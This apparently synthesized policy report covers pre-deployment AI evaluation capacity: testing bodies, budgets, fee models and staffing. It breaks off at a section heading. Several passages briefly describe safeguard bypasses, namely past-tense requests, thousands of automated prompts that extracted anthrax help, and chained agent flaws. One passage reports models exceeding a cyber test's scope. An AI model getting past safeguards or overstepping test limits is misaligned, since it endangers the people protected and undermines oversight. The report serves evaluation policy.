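# Maintaining Government and Laboratory Capacity for Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation

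## What pre-deployment evaluation is and what capacity for it consists of

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to wide use. Testers try to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network, whether its safeguards against such help withstand a determined attack, and whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Developers do some of this testing themselves. Government bodies and outside organisations also do some, mostly under voluntary agreements. The practice is new. The British government announced its testing institute, one of the first two in the world, in November 2023.

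Evaluation results are less reliable than those of a crash test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, current methods do not reliably measure what models can do or how they tend to behave. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and a tester who had not thought of that would have passed those models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, Rost (2026) points out more generally that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The strength of the evidence from a clean result therefore depends roughly on how thoroughly the tester looked, which in turn depends on what the tester has to work with.

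### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, often at length. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, across three campaigns, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-known government tester. Ministers created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without legislation, and renamed it in February 2025. Its roughly 100 staff study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026.

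Its American counterpart has had three names, so documents from different years refer to it differently. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It belongs to the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* places it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) calls it an independent division of the department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes the centre as the US government's main contact for companies that want testing, joint research or advice on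 good practice. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also lists work on standards for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps), evaluation methods for the General Services Administration, and ways of testing a system without exposing confidential data.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has a statutory basis. The Act also provides for an AI Board, a Scientific Panel, an Advisory Forum and authorities in every member state, though Rost found that most of this structure was not yet operating in early 2026.

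Independent evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer. They include research groups such as METR and companies such as Scale AI. In February 2025, Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would develop tests jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and run them for developers. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit what independent evaluators see or choose not to use them.

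### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI's account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI in 2025 is detailed enough to follow from beginning to end, and other cases can fill the gaps. OpenAI is describing its own cooperation with governments, so it probably emphasizes what went well.

The work starts with an agreement between CAISI and the developer. According to MeriTalk, CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These agreements cover information sharing and testing in classified settings, and allow assessment both before and after release.

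Evaluators also need access to the model. The public version will refuse a question about nerve agents, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell what the model knows. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants of this kind, along with prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages, which no real attacker has, let a small team find in weeks what might otherwise take it far longer.

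The evaluators then choose their tests. For hacking ability, UK AISI has used a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. For chemistry, Scale AI and CAISSI have built DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The choice of test can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared safety scores across formats, including multiple-choice questions and "scaffolds" (software that wraps a model so it can work through a task in stages), and found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points, large enough that a model could clear a fixed threshold in one format and miss it in another.

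A model can score low because it cannot do the task or because the tester failed to bring the ability out. Elicitation tries to rule out the second explanation through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Attacks on safeguards call for the same persistence. The New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for help with anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Testers who stop early can also underrate a flaw, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows. The team found two security flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, it combined them with a different kind of attack, which succeeded about half the time.

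Somebody then has to read the transcripts, the full record of what the model did, because mistakes and overreach do not always lower its score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way. The test can still count this as a success. OpenAI disclosed that on 3 August 2026 UK AISI told it about a routine cyber evaluation, begun on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test.

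The findings go to the developer first. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week between May and August 2025, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its purpose is to inform governments about risks as well as to help developers strengthen their systems. It keeps much of its research private, though it published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced the model in April 2026.

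The developer makes changes, and the testers try again. OpenAI repaired some software faults, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained the classifiers that screen conversations. It fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI also says that developing the attacks that still worked set off so many warnings that ordinary monitoring would probably have caught the attacker. NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for details, so its statement is hardly independent confirmation.

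Last, the developer decides whether to release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but carried out its attacks after the product was on sale. The most striking result of the collaboration therefore came after deployment. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can yield more than a single evaluation before launch.

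### Six components, and the scarcest one

Evaluation capacity is the ability to produce a sound evaluation in time to affect a decision. The steps above use up six things:

- money, which pays for people, computing and outside contractors;
- staff, in unusual combinations (UK AISI's team for OpenAI joined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity);
- knowledge of how to elicit abilities and interpret failures, much of it tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work alongside others;
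- tests that still tell strong models from weak ones and that the models have not met in training;
- facilities, such as secure computing and the simulated networks in which a model can attack something without harming anyone;
- access to the model, early enough and deep enough.

These are complements: each is of little use without the rest. A brilliant team with no access to the model can only wait for the release. Put as a formula, with each component measured by the number of evaluations a year that it could support, output is the smallest of the six:

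evaluations per year = min(money, staff, knowledge, tests, facilities, access)

A hypothetical testing body with enough staff for ten evaluations a year, enough secure computing for four, and plenty of everything else could complete only four.

| Situation | Staff sufficient for | Secure computing sufficient for | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff grow by half | 15 | 4 | 4 |
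| Computing doubles instead | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Computing triples instead | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Half the original staff leave | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Seven-tenths of the original staff leave | 3 | 4 | 3 |

When a shortage of computers limits how many evaluations a body can complete, hiring more staff does not increase that number. Half the staff could also leave without reducing it. The annual total would not reveal the loss until more people left, and by then those who could have trained replacements may be gone.

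The annual total also leaves out timing. If the secure cluster holds one evaluation at a time, a body that completes four a year spends three months on each. A developer that offers its model three weeks before launch will get the results more than two months after launch. By the definition above, the body has no capacity for this model, even though it completes four evaluations a year.

The formula is too strict in some places, because components can partly substitute for each other. The inside knowledge that OpenAI supplied saved UK AISI labour, so a larger team with poorer access might have found some of the same faults, more slowly. Outside testers can also replace some of a government's own facilities. Scale AI argues that when developers test with a third party, governments avoid the cost and delay of building test infrastructure in-house. This is partly right, although Scale AI was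 promoting its own testing. Money can buy several of the other components, but building an experienced team takes time, and no budget can buy access from a developer that refuses to give it. Over the few weeks that usually matter before a release, the smallest component is close to a hard limit on capacity.

### Authority and influence

A testing body's authority to stop a release is separate from its capacity to evaluate, and it can have either without the other. People often call a testing body "strong" when they mean that it has this authority.

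*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes what full regulatory authority might look like. Developers would share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies would in time run tests too, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the results fell short, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A legislature could grant all these powers in one vote, but the vote would not create the staff and facilities a regulator needs to judge when to use them. Without those, the regulator would have to approve or delay models without knowing their risks.

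UK AISI, by contrast, cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require a change or block a release, and Rost rates the British arrangement as failing on the power to correct or halt a system. But he finds UK AISI's published evaluations and open-source testing software more transparent than anything purely voluntary regimes offer.

Influence, which is separate from legal power and technical skill, is whether anyone with power acts on the findings. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly was briefed on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) concludes that the evaluations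 had little effect and that the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. The department had both the legal power to impose controls and the technical skill to test models, but very little connected the two. The article relies partly on unnamed sources and is tentative about CAISI's role, so the details may change, but its account doesn't assume that CAISI tested badly.

Transformer contrasts this with UK AISI, which also has no formal powers but has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI may have tested more deeply, or CAISI may have been less free to publish what it found. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing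 its assessments in June 2026, and CAISI had found serious faults in an OpenAI product the year before.

### What a count of 40 evaluations can tell

The easiest thing to measure is the number of tests a body runs. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that remained unreleased. If all of them came after the first agreements of August 2024, CAISI averaged about two a month.

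Companies gave the American body unreleased models more than once, and this small office had a working routine for testing them.

NIST's total of 40 evaluations is a poor measure of capacity. NIST mentions evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research in one sentence, then gives the total of "such evaluations" in the next with no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 were pre-deployment evaluations. It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. Scale AI has run DualChem, a single set of questions, on roughly 30 models, which makes about 30 evaluations if each model is counted separately. UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, with weekly meetings and repeated retesting, might count as one or two.

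Another defect of a running total is that it cannot fall, so a body could lose most of its ability to test and still announce a record number of completed evaluations. CAISI's total could only stay at 40 or rise through the rest of 2026, while the centre lost its director and stopped publishing.

A better record would give the dates when the evaluators got the model, when they delivered their first usable result, and when the developer released it. It would show the evaluation's depth by stating the kind of access, the hours spent on elicitation, and whether anyone read the transcripts. It would also list the faults that the developer confirmed, how long the repairs took, and any decision that changed as a result, such as a delay or an added safeguard. Some of this information is already available. UK AISI's Mythos findings came out six days after the announcement, and OpenAI's repair of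 ChatGPT Agent took one business day. The record would also show that the ChatGPT Agent flaws were found after release, which a plain count does not show.

None of these measures is reliable on its own. The number of faults found depends on the model as much as on the tester, and a body that wanted a high number could report trivial ones. UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new OpenAI model in 2026. If the next model takes sixty hours, the safeguards may have improved, or the team may have lost its most skilled attacker. Counting changed decisions can mislead too, because a sound evaluation that finds no problem should change nothing. Developers could partly address these problems by planting known faults in a test model and seeing how many the evaluators find. This would measure the testers more directly, but it would take time that they could spend on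 real models.

### How a country index scores capacity

Comparisons between countries face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Beijing, November 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (highest) to D, and treats the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

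Testing is a weak area in the index. Fewer than 40% of the countries reach the top two tiers for adversarial testing and system-level evaluation, compared with about two-thirds for setting standards. Only 7 of the 24 reach those tiers for government organisation and resources. The index attributes the uneven record in safety research and adversarial testing to their dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment, which fits the account of capacity given above.

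The scoring measures almost none of those things. Each indicator consists of yes-or-no facts that researchers can check in public documents. For adversarial testing, a country reaches the second-highest tier if domestic institutions have published test results for specific models and evaluation results for whole systems or agents. Company documents count as evidence, so a country with no government testers could qualify if one AI company published both kinds of results. The resources indicator records whether a country has a dedicated budget for AI governance, not how large it is. A country can reach the second tier on this indicator without such a budget if it has a permanent governance body, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and, for example, a training programme for civil servants.

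These criteria don't cover the number of evaluators, the computing power they can use, how early they get access to a model, or how quickly they report. The criteria are also slow to reflect decline, because the index accepts reports published at any time from January 2024 to August 2026. A testing body that stopped publishing reports in June 2026 would keep its credit for earlier work.

The conference's writing group acknowledges much of this. It gives no overall scores, warns against reading the results as a ranking, and explains that a "no" means only that its researchers found no evidence. Public facts also have the advantage that others can check them, unlike CAISI's 40. But a country's tier is very weak evidence of whether its government could properly test a new model in the three weeks before launch.

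## What evaluation costs and who pays

Money is the easiest of the six components to count, yet published figures for the same testing body can differ by half. One writer counts the legislature's annual grant, another adds a loan, and a third compares an annual budget in one country with a start-up fund in another. The sums are small by government standards. The American centre's annual grant of $10 million would pay for about 22 people under the cost model below.

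### What Congress gives the American centre

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. This wording caps the testing centre's funding but guarantees it no minimum. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary by the think tank IAPS of a plan to expand the centre, recommends guaranteed minimums instead.

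CAISI also borrowed $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies replace old computer systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that costed the centre's work in May 2026, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, counting the grant and half the loan. The loan period has ended, so if the centre spent the money evenly, it has a third less for fiscal 2027 than it had for 2026. It may also have to start repaying the loan.

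The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress describes the request as an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, divides the expansion into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The two $11 million figures appear to be separate amounts, which together with the $5 million make up the full request. The request would also support 34 new AI posts.

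The same request would cut NIST's budget by 53.8%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had asked for. Excluding those projects, NIST's main research account would fall by about 14%. The centre would still grow while NIST, which handles much of its administration, shrank.

| Measure | Amount for the centre | Status in late 2026 |
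|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Year ended; a stopgap law continues federal funding |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over two years | Loan period over |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | A request only |
| House spending bill, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Out of committee since May |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Through committee in June |
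| Draft Great American AI Act | Reportedly $100 million | Discussion draft |

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) also wants NIST to fund a new grant programme out of the same $15 million, for work on hardware security for AI chips and ways to verify where the chips are. The committee does not say how much should go to the grants. If they took $5 million, the centre would be back at $10 million for everything else. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill also cuts NIST's research funding, excluding community projects, by $119 million, to $725 million.

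The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) produced a draft on 12 November for its members to amend and vote on. By mid-November its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when they would meet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law runs until 11 December, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that it holds military construction largely at 2026 levels. Stopgaps usually treat other programmes the same way, which would mean $10 million a year for the testing centre.

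The last two measures in the table would not by themselves provide any money. Congress usually passes one law to authorise a programme and another to appropriate funds for it, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised. H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the centre a statutory basis and authorise $20 million a year, but would not appropriate it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that members put off any change to that amount when they approved the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an even earlier stage, as a draft that its sponsors circulated for comment in June.

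Both bills will probably have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Voters told pollsters that AI had strongly influenced their choice, so the new majority may well want to spend more on testing. But incoming committee leaders were already competing over who would handle AI, and a larger authorisation would still need an appropriation to fund it.

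### Britain's budget, and six times or eight

UK AISI has about £66 million a year. The 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave it £240 million. That is £60 million a year if it covers four years and £80 million if it covers three, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and confirmed it in the Budget a few days later. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year and take the annual total above £100 million. Over one year, it would nearly triple the budget, though a body of roughly 100 people would struggle to spend that much well.

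Comparisons usually put the British budget at six to eight times the American centre's. Most of the range depends on whether the American figure includes the loan. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation but only 5.7 times the $15 million that includes half the loan. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, uses $10 million and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Eight is the better figure now that the loan period is over, but it will be out of date as soon as the new British money arrives, because £106 million a year would be almost 14 times $10 million.

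One estimate falls outside the range. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the full version of the expansion plan that IAPS summarised, puts CAISI's budget at "roughly one-tenth" of its British counterpart's. It lists Britain's initial £100 million (about $125 million) beside CAISI's $10 million a year. The British figure was start-up money, so it is a poor comparison for an annual budget.

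The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. That looks too high, because it implies that the US budget is about ten times Britain's. US federal spending is closer to four times total British public spending, which would put the figure at roughly $350 million, still far more than the US spends now.

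### Building a budget from posts

None of these comparisons shows how much money a testing centre needs. To estimate this, the Institute for Progress listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI and estimated the staff needed for each. It also talked to leading evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It then priced two versions of the centre. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run core tests on new American and foreign models for weapons, hacking and hidden backdoors. An "equipped" version, at $84 million a year, would test more widely and more often, work closely with intelligence agencies and take a leading part in international standards.

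The model starts with people. Each post costs about $350,000 a year, which is a senior federal salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs. The model then adds 10% for further overhead. On the resulting base, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

total = personnel × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = personnel × 1.298

Dividing the two published totals by 1.298 gives the budget behind each:

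| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Posts at $350,000 | 57 | 185 |
| Further overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26.0 million | $84.0 million |

The administration's request seeks $16.053 million more for CAISI and 34 posts, or about $472,000 per post. The model's figure, with all the additions, is close to that at about $454,000. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the think tank took its multiplier from an earlier NIST budget.

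The number of posts is less certain. The Institute for Progress divides the equipped centre's work into four streams: $3.5 million to bring expertise into government, $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitor the field and run tests, and $10.2 million for outside relations. If the whole $52 million pays for staff, it covers about 149 posts. The institute assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, which would bring the staff to between 163 and 173 and the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The published figure is "up to" $84 million, so it may include a margin, or the support teams may be larger than the ratio suggests. A reasonable estimate is about 165 to 185 posts. Roughly a quarter of the $52 million is for work other than developing standards and tests or running them.

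The comparison with Britain casts more doubt on the model. At $350,000 each, UK AISI's roughly 100 staff would cost $35 million, only about two-fifths of its $86 million budget. The American model has almost the same total, $84 million, but spends more than three-quarters of it on personnel. Some of the British money may go to outside researchers, and the staff count may leave some people out. But if a centre needed to divide its budget as Britain does, $84 million would pay for far fewer than 185 people.

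### When computing grows faster than the budget

The computing estimate is the one most likely to be wrong. The model sets it at 8% of staff costs, but the actual cost depends on how many tests the centre runs, how long each one lasts and how often it retries them. The Institute for Progress itself points out that elicitation requires experiments with many software set-ups, and each experiment adds to the computing cost.

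Suppose that the cost of running tests triples every year. This is an assumption for a stress test, not a forecast. The computing line then passes $50 million within two years:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $5.7 million | $17.1 million | $51.3 million |
| Total budget needed to keep 185 posts | $84 million | $95 million | $130 million |
| Posts affordable if the total stays at $84 million | 185 | 158 | 77 |

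If its grant stayed the same, the centre would lose more than half its staff in two years. It could instead run fewer tests or make fewer attempts at each, and outsiders would not easily notice. Fewer attempts would also make a clean result weaker evidence.

Costs could rise more slowly. If they doubled each year, computing would reach about $23 million, which would be painful but manageable. Models of a given ability tend to get cheaper to use over time, but a testing centre mostly works with the newest and most expensive ones. The think tank expects some savings on engineers because finished tests should last for years, but tests wear out, which puts that assumption in doubt.

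The more expensive plan, the Federation of American Scientists' proposed "CAISI+", already allows for a larger computing bill. It would cost $67–155 million a year to run, after $155–275 million to set up. Spreading the set-up cost over the proposed five-year congressional authorisation adds $31–55 million a year, bringing the total to roughly $98–210 million a year, compared with $84 million for the equipped centre.

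A larger staff explains little of this. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Policy and support roles make up the other 25–35% of the workforce, so the total would be about 115 to 215 people, a range that includes the equipped centre's 185. Including overhead and contracts but not computing, they would cost $48–91 million a year at the rates in the Institute for Progress model. That leaves $19–64 million for everything else, compared with $5.7 million for computing in the cheaper plan.

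The set-up cost comes mainly from the facility. CAISI+ would hold developers' models on its own computers, in a building secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. The computers are the cheaper part of this. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors, and even at an assumed $50,000 each, 512 would cost about $26 million. The cheaper plan has no such facility and relies on the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Its estimate is therefore lower partly because other agencies would pay for some of the work.

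Both estimates come from people who want Congress to spend more, and neither draws on several years of running costs. They are good enough to show that $10 million is far too little for the tasks CAISI has been given, but not whether the right figure is $80 million or $200 million.

### Paying for it without the developers

Funding for testing has to be steady enough to plan around, and the firms being tested should not be able to influence it. An annual appropriation does well on the second requirement, independence from those firms. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money, América TeVé reports, but the company cannot provide or withdraw that money itself.

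Annual appropriations are much worse for planning. Two months into the year, a manager who wants to hire the 34 people in the 2027 request does not know whether the centre will have $27 million, $15 million or $10 million. Specialists with other offers will not wait to find out. This funding also keeps the centre independent of developers but not of the government, since an administration that dislikes a finding can ask for less money in the next budget.

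Multi-year settlements like Britain's solve part of this problem. A director who knows the budget for three or four years can sign a long computing contract and offer lasting posts. But later ministers can reopen a settlement. They did so in October 2026 in UK AISI's favour, and a chancellor short of money could reopen it to cut funding. The US could copy some of the arrangement without new budget mechanisms. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would let the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, spend $102 million of its money until September 2028. The Federation of American Scientists wants a multi-year appropriation for CAISI+ with its own budget line, and a review by Congress's auditors after three years.

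Loans are a poor way to fund an evaluation centre. The Technology Modernization Fund expects agencies to repay its loans from the money their new computer systems save, but a centre that tests AI models makes no comparable saving. The fund set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments in February 2024 and moved towards full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Repaying half of CAISI's $10 million loan would take six months of its appropriation, and repaying all of it would take a year's. The fund's own budget is also unsteady. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021, took back $100 million in 2024, and is now considering $5 million. The loan was worth having because it kept CAISI going, but loans work only as temporary funding until another source is found.

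The executive branch can also find money without a new law. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of its main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies can lend the centre staff or buy evaluations from it under the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services. None of these sources makes the centre financially dependent on developers. But an agency that buys an evaluation pays to answer its own question, such as whether a particular chatbot is safe for its employees, and has little reason to fund the general tests and skills that all agencies will need when a dangerous model appears. The Institute for Progress calls such measures piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for a limited centre.

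### Letting industry pay

Industry has far more money than NIST and benefits from the testing. One way to use some of that money is through a NIST foundation, a non-profit that the proposed EPIC Act would create to accept gifts from companies and philanthropies. Sponsors introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one. A foundation could move faster than a federal agency and pay for fellowships or joint projects. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as an addition to appropriations, which would still have to fund the core work.

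Donors can stop giving at any time, and gifts are the easiest form of funding for a tested firm to use as leverage. A foundation could refuse gifts from developers whose models the centre tests, or accept them only into a shared fund that the donors do not direct. Refusing them is safer but turns away most of the obvious donors. Philanthropies might then provide most of the money, and some of them have interests in AI companies or strong views about AI policy.

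Gifts in kind raise the same problem. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab is separate from UK AISI, and the credits cost the companies less than their face value. But a testing body would be strongly tempted to accept similar credits, which could cover the $51 million for computing in the stress test above. The developer would then decide how many times the evaluators could run its model.

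Compulsory fees are the more serious proposal, and in drug regulation they have clearly worked in one respect. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a medicine, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers, which made decisions faster. Companies pay whether or not the medicine is approved, so the fee does not buy approval. Supporters also think it fair that firms, rather than taxpayers, pay for a service that lets them sell their products.

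The danger is that the industry gains leverage over the FDA when the fees need renewing. Before Congress reauthorises them every five years, the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. An agency that pays many of its reviewers from fees can't easily walk away from those talks. Companies can press for deadlines that affect every decision, without having to influence any particular one. An AI evaluator with three weeks before a launch is already short of time, so a fee that came with promises of speed could pay for more testers but leave each of them less time to test.

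The drug model also depends on the FDA's power to keep a new medicine off the US market until it approves it, which is why companies pay. CAISI has no such power over AI models. Developers submit them voluntarily, and a fee would give them a reason to stop. There are also so few developers that losing one would matter. If the five companies known to have agreements with the American centre shared the $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million, and losing one would remove a fifth of the budget. To work, a fee would have to be legally required of every developer above a certain size, at a rate fixed in law, whether or not the centre tested that company's models in a given year. This would be steadier than an annual appropriation, and no single firm could threaten to withdraw, though the firms could still lobby together over the rate.

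Fees that federal agencies collect normally go to the Treasury, so Congress would have to let the centre keep its fees. Congress makes such exceptions fairly often. The Senate Appropriations Committee draft allows the International Trade Administration to keep $12 million in fees out of a budget of $590 million.

Outside income can also become a reason to withdraw public money. NIST supports a network of centres that advise small manufacturers, with matching funds from states and service fees. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed to end the $175 million federal share and make the centres entirely self-supporting, according to the House Science Committee. The House bill keeps the money, so the proposal may fail. The drug-fee law guards against fees replacing public money by letting the FDA collect them only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary appropriation above a set level. A similar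 rule for AI testing would give the American centre's budget a floor, which it now lacks.

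## Recruiting and keeping evaluators

A testing centre can spend a larger budget well only if it can find people who know how to test a frontier model. Few such people exist, and most of them work for the companies whose models need testing. Government evaluators need some expertise in both advanced AI and national security. Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but lack expertise in national security.

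### The skills a team needs

Every test depends on machine learning engineering. In September 2026, UK AISI published a recruitment notice, *Misuse Red Team*, for the group that attacks models' safeguards. It wanted candidates with hands-on research experience with language models, papers at leading conferences and the ability to write clean research code. The group's research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, and its research engineers build the software that runs them at scale.

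Cyber security specialists build the simulated networks and judge whether an attack would work on a real one. Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. All of these specialists' work is getting harder because some models surpass expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber security, according to UK AISI. A grader who knows less than the model may miss its mistakes and its dangerous shortcuts.

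Teams also need statistical skills, mostly to avoid reading too much into a few attempts. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred failures in a row lower that limit to 3%.

People with frontier machine learning experience are scarce everywhere. Those who also know biology or chemistry and can get a high security clearance are probably the scarcest. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of a 2025 UK AISI advert for chemistry and biology posts, limits the posts to people who can pass Developed Vetting, a clearance largely restricted to UK nationals. Statisticians are easier to find because universities and other government departments train many of them.

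### How many people there are

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, according to *Chief Research Officer*, its advert for a new co-leader. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees a month earlier, but that figure probably leaves out most non-technical staff. In its model, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses a ratio of support to technical posts that it says is in line with UK AISI's. That ratio would bring the total to about 110 to 117, not counting policy staff.

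In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times the staff of CAISI, the American centre, which implies that CAISI had fewer than about 40 people. The 34 posts in the president's 2027 request would therefore nearly double its staff, or more than double it. The Associated Press reported in November that people had left CAISI, so the present number may be lower.

The European Commission reported that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That figure covers the whole office, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so its safety unit has far fewer people who could test a model.

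NIST lost several hundred employees in 2025 through dismissals and resignations. The agency-wide loss doesn't show how many evaluators left, but a new testing body was especially vulnerable to the cuts because the administration began with people in their first year or two, whom federal agencies can most easily dismiss. Most of the US institute's staff were probably recent hires, since it dated only from 2023 and the Commerce Department was still adding to its leadership in April 2024, as Cooper (2024) reported in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*. Paul Christiano, appointed head of AI safety that April, was still there in July 2026.

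### The pay gap

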